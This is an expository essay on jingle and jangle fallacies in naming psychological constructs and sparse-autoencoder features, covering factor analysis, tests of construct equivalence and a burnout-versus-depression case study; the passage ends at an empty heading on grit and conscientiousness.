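# Jingle and jangle fallacies in naming statistically extracted constructs

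## The two errors and how extracted variables get their names

The jingle fallacy is concluding that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is concluding that two things differ because their names differ. Psychologists have discussed these errors for about a century. Nobody can observe intelligence, anxiety or self-control directly, so psychologists infer them from test scores, and a test's title is often the first thing a reader learns about it. Researchers who study the inside of AI language models have recently encountered a similar problem. They use a statistical procedure to extract thousands of internal variables, and then they or another language model must name each one.

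A construct is the attribute a researcher wants to capture, such as conscientiousness. A measure, or scale, is the procedure that produces a score for it, such as a set of questionnaire items or a laboratory task. A label is the name someone gives to a measure, or to a variable produced by a statistical analysis. Finding out which construct a measure captures can take years of studies, so people are tempted to rely on the label instead.

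### When a shared name becomes an error

Writers differ slightly on where the error lies. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, applies the word "fallacy" to the naming itself, so a jingle fallacy exists wherever two measures with the same name assess different constructs. Gardiner, in *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, a short column on the website Improbable Research, applies it to the mistaken assumption a person draws from reading the names. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, include both steps in their account, in which someone mislabels a measure and the label then leads researchers to treat it as equivalent to another.

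Gardiner's definition is more useful because it places the error in the inference someone draws from a label. "Depression" names a mood disorder, a hollow in the ground and a region of low air pressure, but researchers don't combine data on the three. A shared label does no harm until someone draws a conclusion from it. Gardiner's definition also covers a person who reasons badly from a name but happens to be right, a case the other definition leaves out. Two labels can be the same or different, and so can the constructs they name, which gives four combinations.

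| | The construct is the same | The constructs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | "They share a name, so they are the same" is true, but the name gave no good reason to believe it | The same inference is false: the jingle fallacy does its damage here |
| **Different labels** | "Their names differ, so they differ" is false: the jangle fallacy does its damage here | The same inference is true, again without good reason |

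To tell which column a pair of measures belongs in, researchers need evidence beyond the labels, usually from statistical tests of how the measures relate to each other and to other variables.

Wulff and Mata illustrate the two damaging cells with personality items. Two measures both go by the label "orderliness", but one includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person may keep a very tidy desk, so agreement with the first tells us little about agreement with the second. For the opposite case they take the statement "I finish whatever I begin", which can serve as a measure of "grit" and equally well as a measure of "conscientiousness". (Whether grit and conscientiousness as a whole are one construct is a larger matter than one shared item can settle.)

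Both errors can mislead researchers. In *Naming measurement instruments*, Maksim Rudnev, who writes about survey measurement, imagines a psychologist who compares a new Eggplant scale with a supposedly different Aubergine scale. The two will correlate very well, and the psychologist may conclude that two attributes are related when both scales measure the same thing under different names. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, a jingle fallacy brings in studies of something else and a jangle fallacy leaves out studies that belong. Researchers have many opportunities to make these errors. Wulff and Mata cite a count of the American Psychological Association's database of tests that found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, most of them rarely used.

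Psychologists have worried more about the jangle fallacy than about the jingle fallacy. *Beyond redundancy*, an article on the proliferation of constructs, attributes this to convenience, because standard statistical tools can detect that two measures are redundant, while it is harder to show that one word covers several ideas that differ in scope or mechanism. The article also warns that reviewers who look only for redundancy will tend to remove distinctions that should be kept. Wulff and Mata make a related point about stress. Self-reported stress and a rise in blood levels of the hormone cortisol go by similar words, but there may still be good theoretical reasons to keep them apart.

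### Aikins, Thorndike and Kelley

This worry predates both names. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth were studying whether practice at one mental task improves performance at others. They held that the mind is a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations. Taking "attention" as their example, they argued that the word can properly stand only for a large collection of separate tendencies to attend to particular sorts of data, each of which may work well or badly, mostly independently of the rest. Practising one function need not improve another that goes by the same name, and might even make it worse. A teacher who expected drills in one kind of attention to improve attention in general would be assuming that the word names a single ability.

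Thorndike returned to the problem in his 1904 textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements*. His example, as Kelley retells it in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), was the phrase "college student", which covers men and women, part-time and full-time students, people in residence and people on extension courses, first-years and graduates. Because the phrase sounds the same each time, a listener comes to treat it as one concept. According to Kelley, Thorndike quoted a Professor Aikins, evidently the logician Herbert Austin Aikins, as calling this mistake the "jingle" fallacy, because the classes sound alike but are not enough alike in fact.

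Truman Lee Kelley, a professor of education and psychology at Stanford, then described the reverse mistake, in which people treat two expressions as really different because they sound different, even though they cover the same basic situation. He called this the "jangle" fallacy.

Wikipedia's *Jingle-jangle fallacies* instead credits Thorndike with introducing the idea of the jingle fallacy, and Kelley with later coining the term for the pair and defining both halves. Kelley's own text (pages 62 to 65) does not support this. He credits "jingle" to two people before him and claims only "jangle" for himself. He may well have originated the pairing, since he put both words in his section heading. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter, Pietschnig and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to Kelley's account, tracing jingle to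 page 14 of Thorndike's book and jangle to page 64 of Kelley's, but it omits Aikins.

Kelley was criticizing the "accomplishment quotient", which many schools in the 1920s computed from children's intelligence tests and achievement tests (reading, arithmetic, spelling). It divided the age level of a child's school achievement by the age level of the child's intelligence score. A child with the achievement of an average eleven-year-old and the intelligence score of an average ten-year-old would get 1.10, or 110, and would seem to be achieving beyond their natural ability. The quotient makes sense only if the two kinds of test measure different things. From his own analysis of the correlations, Kelley concluded that general achievement and general intelligence, as the tests of the day measured them, were at least 90 per cent the same. Any judgement that a child was higher in one than the other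 therefore rested on the remaining tenth at most, and he called it "a sheer absurdity" to sort a whole school grade on that basis.

Kelley allowed some exceptions. If a child's two scores lay very far apart, a counsellor could act on the gap after discounting it heavily. Kelley would read an observed quotient of 140, for example, as a true one between 110 and 120. He also thought a comparison between intelligence and a special skill, such as music or handwriting, had a fair chance of being meaningful. Lewis Terman, who had produced the Stanford version of Binet's intelligence test and edited the series in which the book appeared, acknowledged in his introduction that some readers might think Kelley had underrated both intelligence tests and the quotient.

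Kelley granted "a modicum of difference" between achievement and intelligence. He had no objection to using two close words to draw a fine distinction, as when a novelist creates a man who is fearful but no coward, and such men may exist. But he complained that no known method could sort ordinary people separately on fearfulness and cowardice, and that the same was true of achievement and intelligence. He therefore judged a pair of labels by whether anyone could measure the difference between them, not by whether their definitions differed. Psychologists later built formal tests around much the same requirement.

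### How factor analysis produces something to name

Kelley's two labels were names for tests that people had designed for a purpose. In much of modern psychology, researchers instead have to name the result of a calculation, most often factor analysis. In factor analysis, they start from the correlations among many items and look for a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for those correlations.

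Suppose 500 people rate how well each of six statements describes them. Six items give fifteen pairs, and so fifteen correlations. If people who agree with one statement about work tend to agree with the other statements about work, perhaps some single attribute lies behind all of those answers. Factor analysis turns this thought into an equation. For each person and each item,

item score = (loading on factor 1 × the person's level on factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × the person's level on factor 2) + error

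The loading is a weight that links the item to the factor. It is the same for every person, while the level on the factor varies from person to person. The error is whatever the two factors don't account for, such as a misread question, a passing mood, or something that only this item measures. Software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the fifteen correlations. The output might look like this, with invented numbers.

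| Item | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I finish work before the deadline. | .78 | .10 |
| 2. I go back over my work for mistakes. | .74 | .05 |
| 3. I keep going when a task gets dull. | .66 | .20 |
| 4. I start conversations with strangers. | .08 | .80 |
| 5. I speak up early in a group. | .15 | .72 |
| 6. I would rather go to a party than stay in. | −.05 | .64 |

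For a person 1.5 standard deviations above average on factor 1 and 0.5 below average on factor 2, the model predicts a standardized score on item 1 of .78 × 1.5 + .10 × (−0.5) = 1.12, so this person should report meeting deadlines more than most people do. The loadings also predict the correlations between items. If the factors are uncorrelated, the expected correlation between two items is the product of their loadings on factor 1 plus the product of their loadings on factor 2. This is .78 × .74 + .10 × .05, or about .58, for items 1 and 2, and about .14 for items 1 and 4. The model fits if the observed correlations are close to these predictions.

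At this point the factors are still called 1 and 2. To name them, a researcher finds the items with the highest loadings in each column and asks what they have in common.

Suppose two researchers read this same printout. One, who studies performance at work, sees deadlines met, errors caught and dull tasks completed, and calls factor 1 "diligence". The other, who treats anxious patients, sees people who dare not be late, check repeatedly and cannot let themselves stop, and calls it "fear of failure". They may also name factor 2 differently, since "sociability" and "social confidence" both suit its three items. They disagree because they read the same items with different theories in mind, not because either has miscalculated or ignored the data.

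The jangle fallacy can arise once each researcher publishes a short scale built from the items. Some years later, a student who knows only the titles gives both scales to a new group, finds a high correlation, and reports that fear of failure makes people diligent. The jingle fallacy can arise if a third researcher asks supervisors how many hours their staff work and also calls the result "diligence". A reader might then average her findings with those of the first researcher, although long hours and careful checking could have quite different causes.

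A label is often chosen before the analysis. In Rudnev's account of how scales usually develop, a psychologist starts with a working definition, writes and tests items, drops those that perform badly, and changes the response options and factor structure. The scale keeps its original name, even though it may now cover only part of the original idea. He gives the hypothetical example of a project on a broad political outlook that ends with five items about prejudice against immigrants but keeps the broad political title. He recommends naming a scale after the items that remain and what distinguishes it from similar scales. He adds that anyone who tried this would probably search the existing scales first and find that somebody had already made the same one.

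### Why the loadings do not supply the name

The analysis of the six items used only people's numerical answers. If the researcher had replaced each sentence with a code from Q1 to Q6 before running the software, every loading in the table would have been the same. Someone names the extracted variable after the calculation, by reading the sentences alongside the loadings.

Two further properties of the mathematics widen the gap. The first is that a factor's sign is arbitrary. Multiplying every loading in the first column and every person's level on factor 1 by −1 leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. A researcher who had called the factor "diligence" would then need a name like "carelessness".

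The second property, rotation, matters more. An analyst can plot the six items as points, with the loading on factor 1 as the horizontal position and the loading on factor 2 as the vertical one, and then turn the axes through any angle while the points stay put. After a 45-degree turn, item 1 has loadings of .62 and .48 instead of .78 and .10, and item 4 has .62 and −.51 instead of .08 and .80. The predicted correlations all stay the same, including .58 between items 1 and 2 and .14 between items 1 and 4, but the factors may now get different names. All six items load positively on the new first factor, between .42 and .62, so a reader might call it "energy". On the new second factor, the three work items load positively and the three social items negatively, which might suggest the name "work before company".

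Analysts usually choose the angle at which each item loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the others, as in the table above. This solution is simple, and other researchers can look for the same pattern in new data, but it fits the fifteen correlations no better than the solutions at other angles. Part of its appeal is that people find its columns easy to name.

*What are we really measuring?*, an article on psychological scales, argues that factors reflect which words go together as much as which psychological processes do. Items can split into two factors because they use different vocabularies, or load on one factor only because their wording is similar. The article treats this as one of several causes of jingle and jangle problems, along with research traditions that have their own terms and subfields that do not communicate with each other. If the argument is even partly right,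 a researcher who names a factor after the common meaning of its top items may be relying on the same similarity in wording that produced the factor.

The name is still not arbitrary, because the respondents' understanding of the sentences shaped their answers, and the answers shaped the loadings. The loadings rule out many names, such as "height" for the first column, but they leave several that fit, and the researcher chooses among them. The name also does not explain anything. If "diligence" is a word for what people who meet deadlines have in common, then saying that someone meets deadlines because she is high in diligence is circular.

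### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each stage of processing, it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation vector, often contains several thousand numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each piece of information over many numbers and uses each number for many purposes.

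A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to take such vectors apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions, each of them a list of numbers as long as the activation vector, and it rebuilds every vector from a handful of them:

activation vector ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + … , with nearly all the strengths at zero

Most versions also add a baseline vector that is the same for every token. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. It has a direction, which stays fixed after training, and a strength, which changes from token to token and in the usual designs never falls below zero. The dictionary normally has many more entries than the vector has numbers. During training, the researchers penalise both the gap between the original vector and the rebuilt one and the amount of strength in use. The second penalty makes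 the autoencoder "sparse".

In a toy example, the activation vector is (3.9, 2.3, 0.1) and the dictionary holds four directions: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Twice A plus three times D gives (3.8, 2.4, 0), which is close to the activation vector. The autoencoder could rebuild the vector exactly from A, B and C with strengths of 3.9, 2.3 and 0.1, but that would take three active entries instead of two and a total strength of 6.3 instead of 5. If the penalty on strength is high enough, the autoencoder will use A and D despite the small error.

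An SAE's decomposition has nearly the same form as factor analysis. One activation vector corresponds to one person's answers, and each number in the vector to one item. A feature's direction corresponds to a column of loadings, and its strength to a person's level on the factor. But factor analysis describes many items with few factors, whereas an SAE usually has more features than the vector has numbers. The SAE's penalty on feature strength also removes most of the freedom to rotate the directions, because rotated directions would generally need more active features to rebuild the same vectors.

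Psychologists can name a factor by reading the items with the highest loadings, because items are sentences. Researchers can't name a language model's feature this way, because a feature is a direction in the model's activations, and the numbers that make it up have no wording. Their method is more like naming a factor by meeting the people who scored highest on it, without seeing the questionnaire. They run the model over a large body of text, record how strong the feature is at every token, and collect the passages where it is strongest. Then they read those passages and write down what they seem to share.

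Suppose that the strongest passages for feature D are "The judge dismissed the appeal" (strength 9.1), "The court found the tenant liable" (8.8) and "The jury acquitted both men" (8.5). Someone who reads only these will label D "court rulings". Passages with strengths of around 3 include "The referee disallowed the goal" and "The committee turned down her application", so someone who reads those too would write "an authority announces a decision". Both labels fit the top three passages, but a reader who chose the narrower one may later wrongly conclude that D doesn't respond to referees' decisions.

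With thousands or millions of features, people cannot do this reading by hand. They give a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a description, a practice known as automated interpretability. They may then have a model score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The label still comes from reading examples, because the autoencoder trained only on activation vectors, with no descriptions attached. As with the questionnaire, however, the meaning of the text did affect the numbers, since the language model being studied computed them from the text. A label such as "recipes" would therefore be plainly wrong for D.

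Labels that fit the strongest examples equally well can still have different implications for other cases. "Fear of failure" implies that people with high scores should sleep badly before an examination, but "diligence" does not. "Court rulings" implies that D should be inactive when a referee blows his whistle. A researcher can test these implications only by collecting observations that were not used to choose the name.

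## How to test whether two measures capture the same construct

A researcher who suspects that "diligence" and "fear of failure" are two names for one attribute can give both scales to the same people and correlate the scores. If the scales measure the same thing, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Even then, the correlation will be below 1 because every score contains some measurement error. A correlation of .60 might therefore come from two different attributes or from one attribute measured with a lot of error.

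### Correcting for measurement error

Reliability is the share of variance in a score that is not measurement error. On a scale with a reliability of .80, error accounts for a fifth of the variance. Suppose that the errors on two scales are random and have nothing to do with each other. They spread out the scores on each scale, but they don't make the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The observed correlation is then smaller than the correlation between the underlying attributes, by a factor that depends only on the two reliabilities. Dividing by that factor removes the shrinkage:

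corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With an observed correlation of .60 and reliabilities of .80 and .75, the divisor is √(.80 × .75), or about .77, and the corrected correlation is also about .77. Two scales with these reliabilities would correlate at only about .77 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so the observed .60 should be judged against that value.

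The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities used. If the scales had reliabilities of .65 and .60, the same observed correlation of .60 would be corrected to .96. Researchers often estimate reliability from how well a scale's items agree on a single day, which counts a passing mood as part of the attribute. If they retest people a month later instead, the mood counts as error, the reliability usually drops and the corrected correlation rises. Some corrected correlations exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, so either the reliabilities were underestimated, the errors were related, or chance raised the observed correlation.

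### Why the corrected correlation does not settle the matter

Anxiety and depression show why a high correlation may not mean that two measures capture the same construct. Lawson and Robins (2021), in *Sibling Constructs*, report that measures of the two correlate at up to .70. If both scales had a reliability of .85, correcting for measurement error would raise that figure to .82. Lawson and Robins still think it would be a mistake to merge the two constructs. Both involve a general tendency towards negative emotion, but they differ in theory and in their neurobiology. A patient who lies awake worrying about next week's operation is in a different state from one who no longer cares whether it happens, even if many patients go through both.

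A high correlation also leaves more room for differences than one might expect. Suppose X and Y correlate at .80, and X correlates at .50 with some outcome A. The correlation between Y and A must then lie within

(.80 × .50) ± √((1 − .80²) × (1 − .50²))

which runs from −.12 to .92. Y might have no relation to the outcome at all, or a much stronger one than X has. If X and Y correlate at .95, the range is still .20 to .75. And a perfect correlation would show only that two attributes go together in the people studied. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, but a surgeon still needs to know which one to operate on.

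Lawson and Robins use prejudice as an example of the opposite case. Psychologists measure explicit prejudice by asking people about their attitudes to a group, and implicit prejudice mostly by timing their reactions in computer tasks. In meta-analyses, the two correlate at only .17 to .25, although both concern a negative attitude towards the same group. The correlation is low partly because scores on the reaction-time tasks, as is common with laboratory tasks, are not very stable from one occasion to the next. The correction for unreliability can allow for this instability, but it can't remove the effect of the method itself, such as a person's general speed at the keyboard, because that effect is consistent and so counts as reliable variance.

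This effect can be large. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variance in each of two measures comes from one shared attitude, 50 per cent from the method, which differs between the two, and 20 per cent from random error. The measures will correlate at .30. Each has a reliability of .80, so the corrected correlation is .30 ÷ .80, or about .38, even though both measure the same attitude. If instead the attitudes are unrelated and the method is the same, the observed correlation is .50 and the corrected one about .63. A researcher who relied on the corrected correlations would wrongly conclude that the second pair of measures is more likely than the first to capture the same attitude.

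### Adding other methods and outside variables

One remedy is to measure each construct by several methods. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinguishable from measures of other constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed looking for both in a single table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Part of the matrix for anxiety and depression, each measured by questionnaire and by interview, might look like this (the numbers are invented).

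| The anxiety questionnaire correlated with | Same construct? | Same method? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety interview | Yes | No | .60 |
| Depression questionnaire | No | Yes | .45 |
| Depression interview | No | No | .25 |

Researchers hope for this order. If the correlation with the depression interview rose to .55, the anxiety questionnaire would predict interview ratings of depression almost as well as interview ratings of anxiety, and the separate labels would be hard to defend. A shared method could not explain that correlation, since one measure is a questionnaire and the other is an interview.

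Another test is to compare how the two measures correlate with other variables. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of a nomological network, the pattern of relations that a construct is expected to have with causes, outcomes and other constructs. If "diligence" and "fear of failure" are one attribute, the two scales should have similar correlations with school marks, insomnia, sick leave and any other variable.

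Gonzalez, MacKinnon and Muniz (2021), in *Extrinsic Convergent Validity Evidence to Prevent Jingle and Jangle Fallacies*, formally test whether two measures have comparable correlations with external criteria, a property they call extrinsic convergent validity. Because the same people supply all the scores, the two correlations with a criterion are not independent, so comparing them requires a test designed for dependent correlations. Gonzalez and colleagues checked such tests in simulations and tried them on measures of self-control and grit, and on seven measures of people's sense of connection to nature. Different correlations are evidence of a jingle fallacy if the measures share a label, and comparable correlations are evidence of a jangle fallacy if their labels differ.

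Item content can distort any of these comparisons. *Welcome to the jangle (fallacy)* compares a statistics anxiety scale with a mathematics anxiety scale. Their overall scores correlated at .68 to .85 across two samples. The researchers then rewrote the items of each scale to refer to the other subject, so that, for instance, worry about a statistics test could be compared with worry about a mathematics test. The matched subscales typically correlated at about .66 to .92, and much less variance was unique to either subject. Some of the apparent difference between the two anxieties had come from asking about different situations. The researchers also used factor analyses and an experimental test of prediction, and concluded that the two scales are a case of the jangle fallacy.

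### Lawson and Robins's ten criteria

Lawson and Robins object to asking only whether two constructs are the same or different. They call pairs that overlap but are not identical "sibling constructs", and propose ten criteria for judging how similar a pair is and in what ways. Their main example is self-esteem and grandiose narcissism, which psychologists have confused. In 1996 Roy Baumeister and colleagues drew largely on studies of narcissism to argue that high self-esteem is linked to violence, and warned that raising people's self-esteem might be dangerous.

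| What researchers compare | Self-esteem and narcissism |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Both involve a favourable view of oneself, but narcissism adds arrogance and entitlement |
| 2. Expected nomological networks | Theory links self-esteem to health and happiness, narcissism to aggression and failed relationships |
| 3. Observed nomological networks | No overall similarity (agreement of −.05) |
| 4. Correlation between the measures | Usually in the .30s and .40s |
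| 5. Whether all the items form one strong factor | Lawson and Robins knew of no study |
| 6. Whether each measure improves prediction when the other is already in use | Each does |
| 7. Development over the lifespan | Average self-esteem rises from adolescence to middle age while narcissism falls; nobody knows whether the two change together in individuals |
| 8. Causes | In one study of children, parental warmth predicted later self-esteem and parental overvaluation predicted later narcissism |
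| 9. Whether one causes the other | Longitudinal studies disagree |
| 10. Whether one is a passing state and the other the matching lasting trait | Of little use for two stable traits |

The agreement of −.05 in the third row comes from a 2018 study by Hyatt and colleagues. They correlated self-esteem and narcissism with a range of other variables and compared the two sets of correlations. The largest gap was for antagonism towards others, which correlated at .50 with narcissism and −.36 with self-esteem. On the fourth criterion, Lawson and Robins suggest that measures of siblings typically correlate at .20 to .60 and that .80 or more often indicates "twins", though they insist that these are not hard limits. They don't say what correlations between .60 and .80 indicate, and anxiety and depression fall in that range.

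The fifth criterion calls for comparing factor models. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* does this for "attention control", a label psychologists use for both an older and a newer set of laboratory tasks. The study tested whether one factor could account for all six tasks or whether the old and new tasks each needed their own. Two factors fitted better when people first took the tasks and better still when they took them again, so the shared label concealed a difference. But a better fit shows only that the two factors are not identical. With enough participants, two factors will fit better even if they correlate at .95, and few people would care to distinguish factors that similar.

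Lawson and Robins offer no formula for combining the ten results into a verdict, so two research groups could weigh them differently. Their one firm rule is that if someone proposes a new construct and can distinguish it from an old one only by name, other researchers should reject the new label. They prefer to keep constructs separate when there are important conceptual differences.

### Blötner's hypotheses and cutoffs

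Blötner finds the framework too vague about nomological networks. A researcher might predict that two constructs both correlate positively with aggression, confirm this, and learn almost nothing about whether they differ. Blötner wants researchers to predict which construct will have the stronger correlation. In earlier work, he and Andreas Mokros reasoned that violence is central to the definition of everyday sadism but only one of many features of psychopathy, so a sadism scale should correlate more strongly with aggression than a psychopathy scale does. The correlations were similar, which they took as evidence of a jangle fallacy.

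To derive such predictions, a researcher breaks each construct down into its theoretically important elements and sorts these into three groups: more important for X, more important for Y, and shared. Each group supplies outside variables to measure, which Blötner calls criteria. The researcher must also decide in advance what difference between correlations is too small to matter, and recruit enough people to detect anything larger. If X and Y correlate at .40 with each other and at .10 and .20 with a criterion, 500 participants are too few to detect the difference reliably, while 950 are enough. With only 100 participants, even correlations of .10 and .30 would not differ significantly, and a careless researcher could wrongly report a jangle fallacy.

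For the network as a whole, Blötner keeps the index that Lawson and Robins recommend, the double-entry intraclass correlation. An ordinary correlation between two lists of correlations can be misleading because it ignores differences in level. If X correlates at .10, .20 and .30 with three criteria and Y correlates at .40, .50 and .60 with the same criteria, the ordinary correlation between the lists is 1, even though every value for Y is .30 higher. The double-entry version puts the X list followed by the Y list in one column and the Y list followed by the X list in another, then correlates the two columns. The result here is −.54 because this index also responds to differences in level.

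How high must the index be before two networks count as equivalent? Blötner says that Lawson and Robins recommend .60, but they give that figure only as an example of a high value. Other researchers have used about .90. He proposes a cutoff that depends on the case:

cutoff = 1 − (number of criteria on which the correlations differ ÷ total number of criteria)

If X and Y differ on 5 of 20 criteria, the cutoff is .75. A researcher would have strong evidence of a jangle if the whole confidence interval of the observed index lay above .75. Blötner lets the cutoff vary so that two constructs with few differences have to meet a stricter standard of similarity.

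The formula gives odd results at the extremes. If the correlations differ on none of the 20 criteria, the cutoff is 1.00. The index will almost never exceed that, so the researcher would miss the clearest possible jangle. If they differ on ten, the cutoff drops to .50. Suppose that those ten differences are .15 each and that the correlations range widely, from −.60 to .60. The index would then be about .95, and the researcher would declare the two measures redundant even though they differ on half the criteria. Blötner warns that very high or very low cutoffs should cast doubt on the choice of criteria, but a true jangle would also produce a very high cutoff, because the correlations would not differ. His demand for specific predictions and adequate samples seems more useful than the cutoff, which he calls quite simple and invites others to improve.

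He also checked whether measurement error distorts the index. He simulated 10,000 pairs of networks with reliabilities between .70 and 1.00, and correcting every correlation for measurement error typically changed the index by no more than about .02. The correction therefore matters much more for the direct correlation between two measures than for the similarity of their networks, at least when the measures are reasonably reliable.

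### Looking for the errors across whole literatures

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular pair of measures first. In *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, Hanfstingl and colleagues suggest searching whole literatures instead. Researchers would record each study's results and its specifications, meaning its theoretical background, methods and design. Identical specifications with disparate results would point to a jingle. Different specifications with results more alike than expected by chance would point to a jangle. The article is a call for research, and Hanfstingl and colleagues have not yet tried the detectors on data.

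The jingle detector works only if the specifications leave out what differs between the measures. If researchers record in full how "diligence" was measured, the questionnaire and the supervisors' reports will have different specifications, and the detector won't flag them. If they record only the label, it will flag the pair, but it will also flag two studies that disagree because of small samples or different populations. The jangle detector has a more serious problem, because scientists also look for similar results from different methods to show that a finding is robust. Hunger and lack of sleep may both lower test scores by the same amount without being the same thing. To tell such cases from real jangles, researchers would need to include outcomes on which the two constructs should differ, which requires working out their nomological networks after all. The proposal could still help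 researchers find pairs worth testing with little effort, as could comparing the wording of scales using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector.

### Burnout and depression

Most researchers describe burnout as a response to chronic stress at work with three components: exhaustion, detachment from the job or cynicism about it, and feeling less effective at it. Depression involves low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure, often with fatigue. The symptoms overlap, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether burnout is a separate condition or depression under another name. The answer could affect treatment, since a doctor who confuses two different conditions may treat the wrong one.

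Two meta-analyses reached opposite conclusions about whether burnout and depression are the same construct. Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta (2019), in *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety*, judged the two too weakly correlated to be the same. Bianchi, Verkuilen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Burnout a Depressive Condition?*, found a correlation so strong that they doubted whether burnout's main component could be distinguished from depression.

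| | Koutsimani and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 69 studies from 2007 to 2018, with 84,169 people | 14 samples pooled by the research team, with 12,417 people in six countries |
| Burnout scores | Total scores and separate components, from a dozen scales | Separate components, from two families of scales |
| Corrected for measurement error? | No | Yes |
| Correlation with depression | .52 for burnout overall; .51 for exhaustion on the most common scale | .80 for exhaustion |

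The most common burnout scale is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The fairest comparison is between the two figures for exhaustion, .51 and .80. Measurement error may explain the gap, since only the second figure is corrected for it.

Correcting for unreliability can explain only part of the gap between .51 and .80. The correction divides the observed correlation by the average reliability of the burnout and depression scales, so that average would have to be about .64 to raise .51 to .80. Established questionnaires of this kind usually have reliabilities between .80 and .90. The corrected correlation would be .64 at a reliability of .80, .60 at .85, and .56 at .90. On these assumptions, the correction accounts for between a fifth and just under half of the gap.

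The choice of burnout scale can't account for the .80 either. Koutsimani and colleagues suggest that burnout scales other than Maslach's may artificially inflate correlations. In their data, the average correlation was .47 in studies that used the Maslach inventory and .62 in studies that used other scales. But at least 87 per cent of the people in Bianchi and colleagues' samples answered some version of the Maslach inventory.

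Occupation is a better candidate explanation. Koutsimani and colleagues found a correlation of .68 among educational staff, compared with .50 among healthcare workers and .45 among other employees. If both measures have reliabilities of .85, correcting for measurement error raises the .68 to .80. This matches the result from Bianchi and colleagues, at least 44 per cent of whose participants worked in schools. But the effect of occupation is hard to separate from the effects of burnout scale, depression scale and research team, so these figures don't establish that teachers experience burnout differently. Ten of the 69 studies used the Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure. Bianchi or his collaborators ran eight of those ten, and in all eight they paired it with the same depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Studies that used the PHQ also found higher correlations than the rest (.63 against .48).

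The variation between studies suggests that "burnout" may name more than one construct. Koutsimani and colleagues estimated that about 98 per cent of this variation reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Total scores from non-Maslach scales correlated with depression at .75, while the components of the Maslach inventory other than exhaustion correlated at only .41. Hanfstingl and colleagues' detector would flag this difference as a possible jingle. The range of results also allows each side to choose a convenient number. Bianchi and colleagues cite the .75 when they describe the earlier meta-analysis, although its overall result was .52.

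Bianchi and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what counts as a high correlation. If burnout is a syndrome, its components should occur together, and Maslach and her co-authors had written that they should be more closely related to each other than to depression. In the 14 samples, exhaustion was more closely related to depressive symptoms than to detachment or reduced effectiveness. Koutsimani and colleagues had not made this comparison.

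Defenders of burnout could reply that the wording of the questions is partly responsible. Effectiveness items in the Maslach inventory describe accomplishments, while items about exhaustion and depression describe complaints, and this alone could separate the components. It is less obvious why wording would separate exhaustion from detachment, since those items are all complaints. A better reply is that exhaustion was never meant to be the whole of burnout, as Maslach called it necessary but not sufficient. On that view, the .80 shows that an exhaustion score alone can't distinguish a burnt-out worker from a depressed one, though all three components combined might.

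Other objections have had clearer answers. Maslach and Leiter suggested that burnout and depression scales correlate highly because both include items on fatigue. Bianchi and colleagues report that the correlation barely changes when researchers remove those items from the depression scales. Many authors say that burnout concerns work while depression affects the whole of life. But stress at work can also cause depression, and Koutsimani and colleagues concede that depression may begin in one area of life. Authors who make this distinction also tend to compare mild burnout with severe, diagnosed depression, though both vary by degree.

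More recent findings still differ. *Burnout or Depression?*, a 2025 article, compares the .80 with a meta-analysis by Meier and Kim of 69 studies and 46,191 people, which found a correlation of .55 between depression and exhaustion on the Maslach inventory. If that figure was not corrected for measurement error, correcting it with reliabilities of .85 for both measures would raise it only to .65. *Association of Burnout With Depression and Anxiety in Critical Care Clinicians* (2020), by Fischer, Mattos and colleagues, found that burnout was statistically distinct from both depression and anxiety in the answers of 715 intensive-care clinicians in Brazil. Burnout could still overlap heavily with either one, because a statistical test can separate two factors that are very highly correlated.

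On Lawson and Robins's criteria, burnout as a whole looks like a close sibling of depression, and in some samples exhaustion is nearly the same construct as depression. Their observed nomological networks also overlap. Bianchi and colleagues list neuroticism, past anxiety and depression, a bias towards remembering negative words, heart disease and diabetes among the correlates of both. Some studies have found that burnout is more closely related to conditions at work. But burnout items mention work and most depression items do not, so a burnout scale will correlate more strongly with a workload questionnaire because both have items about the job. The rewritten items in the study of statistics and mathematics anxiety suggest a way round this. Researchers could ask about exhaustion and depressive symptoms both at work and in general, then test whether the two still differ in their relations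 to something not measured by questionnaire, such as how quickly people recover after leaving a stressful job.

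## Grit and conscientiousness

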